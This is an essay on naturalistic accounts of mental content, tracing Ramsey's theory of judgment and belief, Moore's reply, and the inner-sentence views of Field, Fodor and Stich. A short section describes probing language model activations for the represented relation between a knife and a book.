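# How Mental Symbols Represent Objects and Relations: Naturalistic Accounts from Ramsey to Language Models

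## What a naturalistic account of representation has to explain

A mental representation is a state of a mind, brain or other system that is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Beliefs, memories and perceptions are familiar examples, and cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by attributing such states to them. There is no agreed explanation of how a physical state comes to be about anything.

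A person glances at a table and judges that the knife is to the left of the book. Bertrand Russell first used this example for perception, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1903 to 1930) discussed it in his half of the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927). The vehicle of her judgment is the physical state she is in when she judges, perhaps a pattern of neural firing or a sentence she pronounces silently. Its content is what it represents to be so, that the knife is to the left of the book. One part of the vehicle may stand for the knife, another for the book, and something in it for the relation of being to the left of. Reference is the relation between such a part and the thing it stands for. Her judgment is true if the knife is to the left of the book, and false otherwise.

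Some of these can change while others stay the same. Suppose someone moves the knife to the other side of the book while she looks away. The truth of her judgment changes, but its vehicle, its content and the reference of its parts do not. A French speaker at the same table may think in different words, and so have a different vehicle with the same content. And someone who judges that the book is to the left of the knife refers to the same two objects and the same relation, but the content of the judgment is different.

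Ramsey thought that truth raises no problem separate from that of judgment. To say it is true that Caesar was murdered is only to say that Caesar was murdered. So explaining what makes a judgment the judgment that aRb (shorthand for "a has the relation R to b") also explains when it is true. The difficulty is explaining the judgment's content. An account of content has to explain why a person's mental state is about a particular knife and not something else, how the state can be wrong, and how a state can concern things that are absent or do not exist. It also has to explain how a state represents a relation and the order of its terms, and why citing the state's content helps to explain what the person does next.

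### Which thing, and how a state can be wrong about it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation from the question of what gives it its particular content. Nobody thinks that river pebbles represent anything, and most researchers think that some activity in the visual brain does. The philosopher Manolo Martínez (2025) reports in *Mental Representation* that they disagree about cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats the two questions as one task because he thinks that understanding content requires answering both.

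It is hard to explain what determines the content of her brain state because there are many candidates. The firing in her brain correlates with the presence of a knife, but it probably correlates more closely with a certain pattern of light on her retina, and yet her judgment is about the knife. The thing on the table is also a piece of steel and a movable object of a certain size, but she judges it to be a knife. An account also has to explain why her state represents the knife while the knife does not represent her state. Likeness alone cannot explain this, because if one thing is like another, the other is also like it.

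A naturalistic account also has to explain misrepresentation, where a state is about something but gets it wrong. Martínez illustrates the difficulty with a toy theory, which nobody has ever held, that a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause the same visual state. On the toy theory, that state means something like "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", so it is correct in both cases. Since anything that causes the state becomes part of its content, the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and much of the work on causal theories in the 1980s dealt with it.

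### Brentano's puzzle

Thoughts about absent or unreal things are even harder to explain. In 1874 the Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano claimed that every mental phenomenon is directed toward an object and that nothing physical is. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, which has little to do with intending. In a 1911 appendix, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano explained why it had puzzled him. If one thing is larger than another or causes it, both exist. But if someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist, and if the thinker correctly denies that the thing exists, it cannot exist. Brentano wondered whether thinking of something is a relation or only "quasi-relational".

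One thing can touch, be near, be to the left of or be caused by another only if both exist, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. If a theory holds that a thought is about whatever caused it, then it provides no object for a thought about Holmes, or about phlogiston, the substance that Kant believed caused combustion, because neither ever caused anything.

Belief also differs from ordinary relations in that what a person believes about a thing depends on how she picks it out. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin in 2001, he kicked the French prime minister, whether or not he knew Jospin held that office. But someone can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, although both names refer to Venus.

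The puzzle also arises for judgments about real objects. Suppose someone judges that a knife is to the left of a book when it is in fact to the right. There is no fact of the knife's being to the left for her judgment to be related to. Russell took the possibility of such errors to show that a judgment does not have a fact as its object. He proposed that it relates the mind to several things at once: the knife, the book and the relation of being to the left, all of which are there whether she is right or wrong. Ramsey agreed, but found it unsatisfactory to stop there without explaining what the mind's relation to these things consists of.

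Russell had a comparable device for what does not exist. He analysed the claim that the fairy king does not exist as a denial that exactly one thing is both a king and a fairy. The terms in that denial stand for properties a thinker can be acquainted with. If the device works, a theory can start with simple representations of existing things and explain representations of fairies by how those simple representations combine. But the device does not obviously work for ordinary names. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* sets out the objection, due to Saul Kripke among others, that such names are not shorthand for descriptions. Hesperus might not have been the brightest object in the evening sky, but it could not have failed to be Hesperus.

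### Order, and what content explains

An account that relies so heavily on combination must also explain how symbols combine. "The knife is to the left of the book" and "the book is to the left of the knife" involve the same three items: the knife, the book and the relation of being to the left of. A list of referents therefore does not determine which of the two a person judges. Ramsey saw that the names have to be "united in a way appropriate to aRb rather than to bRa". Marking which thing fills which place in a relation is now called binding.

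Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982) says that a system that can represent that a is F and that b is G should also be able to represent that a is G and that b is F. Martínez reports that many theorists take meeting this constraint to be enough for having concepts. The constraint extends naturally to relations, so anyone who can judge that the knife is to the left of the book should also be able to judge that the book is to the left of the knife. A creature that had one undivided signal for the first arrangement and no way to represent the second might still represent something, but there would be little reason to credit it with separate representations of the knife, the book and the relation.

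When the woman at the table reaches to her left without looking and her hand closes on the knife, a neuroscientist could in principle trace the causal chain from retina to muscle without mentioning a knife. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, accepts this. Vehicles act on one another through their physical properties, so a complete causal description of the inner transitions and bodily movements can leave content out. But that description would be the same whatever surroundings the brain was in, so it does not explain why the movement got her a knife. Content connects what happens inside her with the things outside on which her success depends.

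Misrepresentation also explains outcomes. In one of Shea's examples, a man misrepresents the time by fifteen minutes, which explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has left.

An account of representation can also attribute too much content if it treats every success as evidence of representation. A fielder might catch a ball by working out where it will land, or just by running so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity. Martínez notes that computation and representation play no meaningful role in the second explanation. Both methods can produce the same catch, so whether a system represents the landing place depends on how it performs the task, which its success alone does not show.

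### What "naturalistic" rules out

A naturalistic account explains content by facts that do not involve meaning. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". For Shea, the account must connect content in an illuminating way with non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative properties. It must also allow that content depends on the physical facts, so that two situations alike in every physical respect would not differ in content. It need not define content in the language of physics. Biology does not reduce its concepts in that way either, and it is still accepted as a natural science.

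A naturalistic account cannot say that someone's mental state is about a knife because she means the knife, since that uses the notion in need of explanation. Nor can it appeal to an image of a knife that the state calls up, since the image is also a representation and its content would need explaining too. Appeals to what the experience feels like fall outside the project because conscious feeling is at least as puzzling as content, though Shea grants that a theory of that sort could turn out to be true.

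The condition that the facts be non-normative looks the hardest to meet, since a belief can be correct or incorrect, and correctness sounds like a matter of what ought to be so. Naturalists usually reply that truth and falsity are descriptive, because calling her judgment false compares its content with the table and implies no command. They still have to explain where the standard comes from. Donald Davidson, Kripke, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam all either doubted that the programme could succeed or gave reasons for scepticism. Shea holds that, without a compelling argument in advance that the project must fail, we can judge it only by its results. That seems right, so we have to check each theory against the requirements separately.

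### Original and derived content

Maps, road signs and printed words get their content from people. The distances between symbols on a map mirror distances on the ground, but a small cross stands for a church because of a convention among map-makers and readers. Philosophers call such content derived. Original content is content that a state has without anyone interpreting it.

A thermometer is more instructive because only part of how it represents temperature depends on interpretation. The height of the mercury varies with the temperature whether or not anybody interprets it. But if atmospheric pressure varies by law with temperature, the height carries information about pressure just as well. People take it to show temperature because of the scale the maker engraved and the use they make of the instrument. If the mercury sticks at 20 degrees on a freezing night, the reading is wrong by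 the maker's standard, but nothing in the glass and mercury alone makes it a mistake. A correlation that nobody interprets therefore falls short of content that can be false, and much of the later debate concerns what to add to it.

Not every representation can get its content from another. The word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats. If those thoughts got their content from somebody's interpretation, the content of that interpretation would need explaining too, and so on without end. Shea therefore looks for original content, which does not derive from other content, in at least some mental representations, while allowing that one could look for it in public sentences. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived content, because natural selection produced the minds that supposedly have the original kind. Even on his view, a naturalistic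 account has to explain how content arose in a world without interpreters.

### Content, meaning and understanding in a language model

Naturalistic accounts of representation address whether a system's inner states have content. This is a different question from whether its words mean something, since a printed timetable means something to passengers whatever goes on inside the printer. It is also different from whether the system understands or feels anything. In one experiment, a subject with blindsight, who could discriminate things in a region where he reported seeing nothing, looked at two drawings of a house that differed only in that one house was on fire. He insisted that the drawings were the same, but when pressed he chose the house without the fire more often than chance would predict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers take such cases to show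 that a state can have content without any conscious component. Others, including John Searle, hold that a mental state must at least be capable of becoming conscious.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes a way to avoid part of this dispute for artificial systems. He suggests defining generalised counterparts of belief and desire that do not require a mind, and leaving open whether a system also has the genuine mental states.

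A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. If the model represents anything, its activations are the most likely vehicles of representation. Pretraining adjusts the network on an enormous body of text so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in that text. Fine-tuning then trains it further, for instance on answers that people have rated or on tasks whose results a program can check.

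Suppose a language model is given the sentence "The knife is to the left of the book." A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from the model's activations, such as which object is on the left. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. So researchers also change the activations while the model runs, for example by replacing them with those from a sentence in which the knife and the book are swapped, and check whether the model's answer to "Which is on the left?" changes too.

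## Ramsey's account of belief, 1926 to 1929

Ramsey took his problem from Bertrand Russell, who had already changed his answer to it. In the early 1900s Russell held that a person who believes something stands in a relation to a single object, which he called a proposition. The proposition that Andrew loves Beatrice was an abstract thing, not a sentence, and its parts were Andrew, Beatrice and the relation of loving. It was either true or false, and Russell thought truth and falsity could not be analysed further.

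Sullivan and Johnston argue in *Judgements, Facts and Propositions* that false propositions were Russell's main reason for giving up this theory. The proposition that Andrew loves Beatrice has the same parts as the proposition that Beatrice loves Andrew, but the two must differ. The obvious difference is that in the first, loving relates Andrew to Beatrice. But if loving relates Andrew to Beatrice, then Andrew loves her and the proposition is true. So anyone who tries to describe a false proposition describes something that cannot be false.

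In 1910 Russell replaced the single object of judgment with several. His judgment that A loves B, he wrote, is "a relation between me and A and love and B". Sullivan and Johnston write the old theory as J(s, <aLb>), in which the subject s has a relation to one complex thing, and the new one as J(s, a, L, b), in which s has a relation to three things that need not be connected to each other. The judgment is true if there is a fact in which a has the relation L to b and false if there is none, so a false judgment doesn't need a false object.

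Ramsey agreed with Russell's conclusion and thought it also applied to perception. Russell still held that a perception has a single object, a fact, because he thought perception could not be mistaken. Ramsey imagined a speaker who cannot see the table, wrongly supposes that the knife is to the left of the book, and says that someone else perceives that it is. The statement is false, but it makes sense. So the words "that the knife is to the left of the book" cannot name a fact, since there is no such fact. Ramsey argued that they do not describe a fact either. "The death of Caesar" and "the murder of Caesar" can describe the same event, yet someone may be aware that Caesar died without knowing that he was murdered.

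Ramsey was dissatisfied because Russell had said how many things the relation of judging connects but almost nothing about what the relation is. He compared this with Russell's treatment of "The King of France is wise". Someone could say that this sentence asserts some relation or other between kingship, France and wisdom, but that would be "miserably inferior" to Russell's theory, which explains exactly what the relation is. The formula J(s, a, L, b) also leaves open whether s judges that a loves b or that b loves a. Ramsey suggested that Russell's many-termed relation might be built out of two-termed ones, each connecting one part of a person's mental state with one object. He spent most of his half of the symposium with Moore trying to carry this out.

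### Why the problem is judgment and not truth

Ramsey held that "it is true that Caesar was murdered" means only that Caesar was murdered. This does not cover sentences like "he is always right", which do not specify what he asserts. Ramsey rewrote that sentence as "for all p, if he asserts p, p is true", and argued that "is true" is there only because English grammar requires a verb. If all statements had the form aRb, the sentence would become "for all a, R, b, if he asserts aRb, then aRb". This version does not use the word "true", but "he asserts aRb" still needs explaining.

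Ramsey called "there exists a fact that a has R to b" a periphrasis, a longer way of saying that a has R to b, so it does not help to say that the assertion is true if such a fact exists. For this reason many commentators credit him with a redundancy theory of truth, on which the word "true" adds nothing. Sullivan and Johnston think the label is misleading, because he denied only that there is a problem of truth separate from the problem of judgment.

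### Names joined in the mind

Ramsey limited his account to beliefs that a person expresses in words, or possibly in images or other symbols. The mental side of such a belief consists of connected words, which the person may speak aloud, say silently or merely imagine. A feeling of belief or disbelief accompanies them. For simplicity, he supposed that the thinker uses a perfectly regular language with the notation of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Some signs in this language are names, and each name means an object.

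Ramsey's word "feeling" is easy to misread, and in a footnote he allowed the reader to replace it with "specific quality" or with "act of assertion" and "act of denial". He had already explained in *Truth and Probability*, a 1926 essay he did not publish, why he could not mean a feeling of conviction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he pointed out there that people don't feel strongly about things they take for granted, though these are among the beliefs they hold most firmly. In the same essay he connected a person's degree of belief with the odds at which they would bet, and judged habits of thought by how often they lead to truth.

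Ramsey used names to explain the simplest beliefs. A thinker believes that aRb by having names for a, R and b connected in his mind, together with a feeling of belief. Ramsey noticed that this is too simple, because someone who believes that bRa has the same three names connected in his mind. His solution was to take the name of R to be the relation that the writer sets up between "a" and "b" by writing "aRb", rather than the letter "R".

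On Ramsey's proposal, the sentence "Andrew loves Beatrice" contains two names, "Andrew" and "Beatrice". The first comes before the word "loves" and the second comes after it, and this relation between the names stands for loving. If "loves" also named something, the sentence would be only a list of three names. In "Beatrice loves Andrew" the same relation runs the other way, so the two sentences differ in a way that can correspond to the difference between the two situations. Russell had considered a similar idea in 1904 and rejected it because he held that the presentation of a relation is not itself a relation. Sullivan and Johnston observe that Ramsey and Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus* Ramsey had translated as an undergraduate, both simply denied Russell's premise.

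This solution distinguishes the two vehicles, but it does not explain why each represents the situation it does. Speakers of a language that put the lover last would write "Andrew loves Beatrice" to mean that Beatrice loves Andrew, without any error in word order. So some further fact about how a thinker uses the arrangement must tie the first place to the lover. Ramsey mentioned "various other difficulties of the same sort" and moved on to logical words.

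### What "not" does

Ramsey rejected J. A. Chadwick's 1927 suggestion that logical words such as "not" name relations. On Chadwick's view, "this is not red" asserts a relation of negation between a thing and redness. Ramsey objected that "not-not-p" would then be about an object called *not* and would say something different from "p", whereas he thought they plainly said the same thing. He pointed out that if people negated a sentence by writing it upside down, negating it twice would bring back the original.

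In Ramsey's account, a thinker at first has no negative sentences in his mind, only two opposed feelings, belief and disbelief, that he can have towards "p". He needs the word "not" to tell other people that he disbelieves something. By association the word then enters the language he thinks in, and sometimes he feels belief towards "not-p" where before he would have felt disbelief towards "p". Ramsey said the central difficulty of the subject was to explain in what sense these two states are equivalent. His answer was that they share many of their causes and many of their effects.

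Suppose two people want the knife. One disbelieves "the knife is to the left of the book", and the other believes "the knife is not to the left of the book". Seeing an empty space to the left of the book could have caused either state, and neither person will reach there for the knife. Ramsey said that the two states express the same attitude because they share these causal properties. Believing "the knife is to the left of the book" has different causal properties and expresses a different attitude.

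Ramsey wished he could define the relevant causal properties more precisely. No single action always follows from believing that the knife is on the left, since a person who does not want a knife may do nothing, and some effects, such as those of the words' rhythm, are irrelevant. He also required these properties to be so connected with a, R and b that only something composed of names for a, R and b can have them. He took this to be what people mean when they say that the meaning of a sentence results from the meanings of its words.

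### Two sentences and four possibilities

A person can also believe that one of two things is true without knowing which. Let p be "the knife is in the drawer" and q be "the scissors are in the drawer". Each may be true or false, so there are four possibilities, and n such sentences give 2ⁿ. Following Wittgenstein, Ramsey held that the meaning of a compound sentence is given by which possibilities make it true and which make it false.

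| p (knife in drawer) | q (scissors in drawer) | "p or q" | "p and q" | "not-p" | "p or not-p" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | agrees | agrees | rejects | agrees |
| false | true | agrees | rejects | agrees | agrees |
| true | false | agrees | rejects | rejects | agrees |
| false | false | rejects | rejects | agrees | agrees |

Someone who believes "p or q" rejects only the last row, in which the drawer contains neither. "Not" swaps agreement and rejection in every row, and "and" keeps only the rows with which both of its parts agree. These two rules fix the meaning of every sentence built from p and q with "not" and "and". "P or not-p" rejects no row, so Ramsey said that it expresses no belief, and a contradiction, which rejects every row, expresses no possible attitude. That leaves fourteen attitudes that a person can take to the contents of the drawer. The table also explains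 logical inference. "P or q" follows from "p" because every row that agrees with "p" also agrees with "p or q".

Ramsey took the rows, and nearly all of his view of logic, from Wittgenstein, as he acknowledged. He added an account of how a sentence comes to go with a particular set of rows. Reviewing the *Tractatus* in 1923, he had complained that its theory was "really only an account of what senses there are" and left out which sentences have which senses. Sullivan and Johnston identify this as the gap that his pragmatism was meant to fill. On Ramsey's view, a sentence rejects a possibility if believing the sentence has the right causal properties, which means, very roughly, that the thinker disregards that possibility when acting. For example, a man who wants to cut a piece of string and believes "p or q" goes to the drawer and makes no plans for finding it empty. Ramsey said that he did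 not know how to explain this accurately.

### The chicken and the caterpillars

Before turning to beliefs expressed in words, Ramsey described a simpler kind. People may say that a chicken believes a sort of caterpillar is poisonous, and mean only that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences with them. The mental side of this belief is part of the chicken's behaviour, and its objects are the kind of caterpillar and poisonousness. Ramsey thought the relation between the behaviour and these objects would be very difficult to analyse exactly, but that the pragmatists might well be right that the chicken's actions are related to them by being useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous.

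He then generalised, and in the symposium text was willing to count as a belief that p "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition". (Later writers quote a slightly different wording, "any set of actions".) Such a belief is true if p, and so if the actions are useful. If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken's belief is false and it misses a meal it could safely have eaten. The chicken can therefore be mistaken without it or any observer having to interpret anything.

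The paper contains two accounts of what gives a belief its content. For a person who thinks in words, the content depends on which objects the names in the sentence stand for, how the names are arranged and what believing the sentence causes. The chicken has no names, so the content of its belief is whatever condition makes its behaviour useful, and nothing in the chicken has to stand for caterpillars or for poison.

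Ramsey wrote that he did not want to belittle the chicken's kind of belief, but he set it aside to discuss beliefs expressed in words, which he considered the proper subject for logical criticism. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, extend his causal theory of the chicken's belief to beliefs of every kind, and success semantics, a theory that later philosophers built on the chicken passage, applies a version of it to people. Sullivan and Johnston reply that a theory of this general type gives a belief its content regardless of how the belief is composed, although composition was the main feature of the beliefs Ramsey cared about.

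The text supports Sullivan and Johnston's reading of what Ramsey was offering in 1927. But he still saw a connection between the two kinds of belief. He asked why anyone should want to feel belief towards the names "a", "R" and "b" when aRb, and answered that the effects of doing so are more often satisfactory. At the end of the paper he defined pragmatism as the view that the meaning of a sentence depends on the actions that asserting it would lead to, or more vaguely on its possible causes and effects. He said he was certain of this, "but of nothing more definite".

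Ramsey could not simply have applied his account of the chicken's belief to people. What people do depends on what they want as well as on what they believe, and the formula about useful actions does not separate the two. A farmer who believes that the caterpillars are poisonous will keep his hens away from them. But if he wants to be rid of his neighbour's hens, the same belief may lead him to leave the caterpillars where those hens will find them.

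### What Ramsey set aside

In his paper, Ramsey assumed that names mean objects and chose not to explain how. He granted that the relation between a name and its object may be far more complicated than it looks. But he thought a logician gains nothing from an ultimate analysis of names and the objects they signify, just as a chess student gains nothing from discussing the atoms in the chessmen.

The comparison with chess is fair for logic, because which sentences follow from which does not depend on how "knife" comes to mean knives, just as the rules for a bishop do not depend on the wood it is made of. It works less well for the question Ramsey began with, because a bishop, unlike a name, does not stand for anything outside the game. An account of what makes a judgment the judgment that the knife is to the left of the book must include what makes one of its parts a name of the knife. Ramsey's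 account of "not" also depends on an explanation of naming. To say that a foreigner whose language we do not know believes that a does not have R to b, we have to say that his state has the causal properties of disbelief combined with names for a, R and b.

In this simple case, Ramsey could specify the attitude for a speaker of any language. In a footnote to the same passage, he also admitted that he thought this impossible for more complicated beliefs, such as believing that p or q, "except by reference to a particular language". This is a serious limitation. In 1923, according to Sullivan and Johnston, he had rejected one way of completing Wittgenstein's theory partly because it would explain meaning only relative to a language, when the question was what it is for a sentence in any language to have a given meaning.

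He described his own pragmatism as "very vague and undeveloped", and the rest of the paper bears him out.

### Moore's reply

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, the other speaker at the symposium, spent about a third of his reply trying to establish what Ramsey was analysing. Part of his difficulty was that there are many ways to judge that Caesar was murdered. A person may be thinking of Caesar as the author of *De Bello Gallico* or as the man whose bust is in the British Museum. Someone who says "I am now judging that Caesar was murdered" reports only that he is doing so in one way or another. Moore also complained that Ramsey, by supposing a thinker with a perfect language, had given up analysing the beliefs people actually have.

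Moore objected to the claim that words are parts of a belief, because the words in which he expressed a belief seemed to come after it. He also thought that many beliefs are about something before the mind, such as a patch of colour or an image, for which the thinker has no name. Whatever feeling makes them beliefs would have to attach to the patch or image itself. Ramsey could reply to the first objection that silent words precede the spoken ones, but that would not help with a belief about an unnamed patch of colour.

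Moore's most important objection, made in a single sentence near the end, is that the names in a person's mind must not only mean the right objects but also be understood by that person. Someone could repeat a sentence in a language he does not know, with each word keeping its usual meaning, and feel sure that the sentence was true without believing what it says. Ramsey might have replied that understanding a name consists in its causes and effects in a person's thinking, which would fit what he says about "not". But then he would have had to use causal properties to explain names as well as logical words, and he had not attempted this.

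Moore defended a correspondence theory of truth. He accepted that "it is true that p" and "p" entail each other, but held that they can still be different propositions, because only the first is about a relation of correspondence between a judgment and a fact. Ramsey's view required that propositions that entail each other be the same. Moore saw no reason to accept that principle and took his own account of truth as a reason against it.

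He was more sympathetic to Ramsey's account of "not". He found no evidence for Ramsey's assumption that disbelieving p and believing not-p are two different occurrences. But he had a feeling, which he did not much trust, that the meaning of "not" must somehow come from disbelief, and he thought a view like Ramsey's very likely true.

### True beliefs and maps, 1927 to 1929

Ramsey worked on a book called *On Truth* between 1927 and 1929, and the manuscripts were first published in 1991. In them he defined truth by saying that "a belief is true if it is a belief that p, and p". More explicitly, a belief B is true if, for some p, B is a belief that p, and p. If B is a belief that Caesar was murdered, then B is true if Caesar was murdered and false if he was not.

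Rumfitt (2014), in *Truth and Meaning*, stresses how far this is from Ramsey's 1927 theory. In 1927 Ramsey applied "true" to propositions, and then argued that both the word and the apparent reference to propositions disappear when one spells out what is meant. In the later account, he applied "true" to a person's actual mental states, which have causes and effects. Calling B true now says something about B, and the definition does not mention Caesar or murder. Rumfitt suggests that Moore's objections may have prompted the change.

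The definition uses the phrase "is a belief that p", and it would be circular if the only explanation of that phrase were that the belief is true if p and false if not. Ramsey knew this, according to Rumfitt, and proposed to explain what a man believes by how he would behave. His friend R. B. Braithwaite gave the idea a form that is easier to assess, in which to believe that p is to be disposed to act as if p in circumstances where it matters whether p. This allows for the farmer who wants to be rid of the hens, because leaving the caterpillars in place is one way of acting as if they were poisonous. But "acting as if p" must itself be explained without appeal to what the man believes, and Braithwaite's phrase does not provide that explanation.

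Ramsey used the term "propositional reference" for what distinguishes a belief that p from a belief that q. He had found that the truth of a mental state depends on its propositional reference, and he opened the chapter *Judgment* (Ramsey, Rescher and Majer, 1991) by calling the analysis of propositional reference the next task.

In "General Propositions and Causality", which he finished in 1929, Ramsey wrote that a belief of the basic sort "is a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". A map has arranged parts, like the sentences in his 1927 account, and people act on it, as the chicken acts on its experience. This makes the comparison attractive, but Ramsey did not explain how a belief comes to be a map of one place rather than another. Printed maps can't be used to explain this, because their content is derived from the thoughts of the people who make and use them.

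He used the comparison mainly to correct his earlier view of general beliefs. In 1927 he had treated "all men are mortal" as a very long conjunction of statements, one for each man, that he is mortal. The thinker need not have a name for every man, because by "a peculiar law of psychology" the general sentence has the same effects that the conjunction would have. By 1929 he had rejected this view, arguing that an endless map would be useless to steer by, since the journey would end before anyone reached its remoter parts. He now held that a general belief is a rule for forming particular beliefs: if I meet a man, I shall regard him as mortal. Such a rule is neither true nor false, though one can refuse to adopt it.

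### Whether the theory can reach its aim

Ramsey died in January 1930, aged twenty-six, with the book unfinished. Later philosophers disagree about how much he had achieved. *Ramsey on judgment* (2004) largely follows a reconstruction by Brian Loar. It praises the depth and originality of Ramsey's attempt but concludes that he could not accomplish what he wanted with the means available in "Facts and Propositions". Gruber, Stjernberg and colleagues are more favourable in *Ramsey on Judging and Believing* (2023), arguing that his theory of belief satisfies conditions that recent theories impose and in some respects goes beyond them.

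These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Gruber and colleagues also draw on Ramsey's other papers and manuscripts, where behaviour has a larger part. If we consider only the 1927 paper, the pessimistic verdict seems right. Ramsey can say that two states express the same attitude if they share the relevant causes and effects, but he needs a way to pick out the relevant ones. His best description is that the thinker acts in disregard of certain possibilities. Identifying those possibilities requires already knowing what the simple sentences mean, which depends on what their names mean. So the causal part of the theory could explain "or" and "not" given an account of "knife" and "drawer", but Ramsey had not offered one. His example of the chicken might have suggested such an account, but the chicken does not use names.

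## Thoughts as inner sentences: Field, Fodor and Loar, 1972 to 1990

In the early 1930s, soon after Ramsey's death, many scientifically minded philosophers suspected that words like "true" and "refers" had no place in a scientific description of the world. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski changed their minds by defining truth, for certain languages, without using any such words. If his definition had done everything he claimed for it, it would also have supplied the account of names that Ramsey left out. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, argued that it fell short because it explained truth in terms of reference without explaining reference itself.

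### Truth from reference

Take a simplified German with two names, "Frankreich" and "Deutschland", and one predicate, "ist föderal" (is federal). Speakers make a sentence by putting a name before the predicate, and they can negate sentences or join them with "und". Three rules settle which sentences are true:

1. A name followed by the predicate is true exactly when the name refers to something and the predicate applies to that thing.
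2. The negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not.
3. Two sentences joined by "und" are true together exactly when each is true.

"Deutschland ist föderal" is true because "Deutschland" refers to Germany, "ist föderal" applies to federal countries, and Germany is one. "Frankreich ist föderal" is false, so its negation is true, and so is the sentence that joins this negation to "Deutschland ist föderal" with "und". Speakers can keep building sentences this way without end. Field thought it extremely important that the rules determine whether each one is true from what the two names refer to, what the predicate applies to and which countries are federal.

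But the first rule contains "refers to" and "applies to", and Tarski had promised to use no semantic term that he could not reduce to other terms. He kept his promise by listing the cases. A name refers to an object exactly when the name is "Frankreich" and the object is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the object is Germany. "Ist föderal" applies to a thing exactly when it is federal.

The list is correct, but it does not explain why "Deutschland" refers to Germany. Field compared it with a definition of valence, the number that represents how a chemical element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing each element with its number, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. Chemists instead looked for the properties of atoms that give an element its valence, and found them early in the twentieth century. If lists were good enough,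 Field remarked, one could make witchcraft compatible with physics by listing every witch with her victims. The list also needs a new line whenever speakers coin a name, though the three rules do not change, and it cannot be used to work out what would have been true if Germans had used "Deutschland" for France.

Field wanted more than a list because he was a physicalist. He held the high-level empirical hypothesis that physical facts can in principle explain chemical, biological, psychological and semantic ones. If one of a woman's sons has haemophilia and the other does not, geneticists infer that the two eggs differed in a gene, and a physicalist expects to find a physical difference between the eggs. Similarly, some physical facts should explain why "Deutschland" refers to Germany. Otherwise physicalists would have to give up talk of reference, as they have given up talk of reincarnation.

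Field expected W. V. Quine to reply that "true" is already clear enough, since everyone accepts that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Field agreed that the word was clear, but argued that "gene" was also clear before anyone knew the chemistry, and its clarity did not show that it fitted with physics. I find this convincing as long as truth and reference help explain something, a question Field conceded needed "much closer investigation".

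### Two relations in place of one

In "Mental Representation" (1978), Field turned from sentences to beliefs. His subject was what he called Brentano's problem, that of giving a "materialistically adequate account of believing, desiring and so forth" (quoted in Moran 1996). He divided the relation between a believer and what she believes into two: a person believes that p if she has a certain relation to a sentence in her head, and that sentence means that p. The first relation, between the person and the sentence, depends on what the sentence does inside her. The second, between the sentence and what it means, depends on how the sentence's parts are related to the world.

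Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, illustrated the first relation with a fantasy in which surgeons open his head and find a tiny screen covered with English sentences. If the text were Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, nobody would take it for his beliefs. Even if the screen showed exactly what he believes, with "there is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant arrives and vanishing when it leaves, that would not be enough if removing the screen made no difference to his thought or behaviour. But suppose a device scans the screen, finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and adds "Sven loves pasta", which it would not do if "Sven is an Italian" were covered. If the sentences also guided action in the right way, Stich thought, it would be safe to say that believing is a relation to them. Real brains would need some neural code in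 place of the screen, and he doubted that anyone could say in general when a brain state encodes a sentence.

If someone stores a sentence in a different way, so that it leads her to try to make it true, the sentence could be a desire. This account separates belief from desire, which Ramsey's formula about the chicken's useful actions did not. It also helps with Moore's complaint that people have beliefs about things they have no name for, because an inner symbol need not be a word of any public language.

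Field could use rules like the three above for the second relation. An inner sentence for "the knife is to the left of the book" would need another rule to determine which name goes with the thing on the left. This still leaves unexplained what makes the simplest parts refer.

### The language of thought

The best-known case for inner sentences is in Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor began with the explanations psychologists already gave. They explained choice as working out the likely results of each available action, learning a concept as testing hypotheses against examples, and perception as inferring what is there from sensory stimulation. These are all computations, and Fodor argued that a computation needs symbols to work on. Animals and infants choose, learn and perceive without speaking, so the symbols cannot be words of a spoken language. According to the Stanford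 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor later held that thinking consists in chains of mental events that instantiate mental representations.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, later arguments appeal to features of thought that inner sentences would explain, such as how many different thoughts people can have. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) considered thoughts of the form "n times m equals q", where n and m have twelve figures and q has twice as many. Most are unbelievable, but a person can entertain any of them. He estimated that the number of such thoughts has about forty-six digits, while the number of seconds since the beginning of time has about eighteen. It is hard to see how anyone could be capable of so many thoughts without building them from a smaller set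 of parts. Critics reply that connectionist networks are better models of the mind, or that some thinking uses maps and images.

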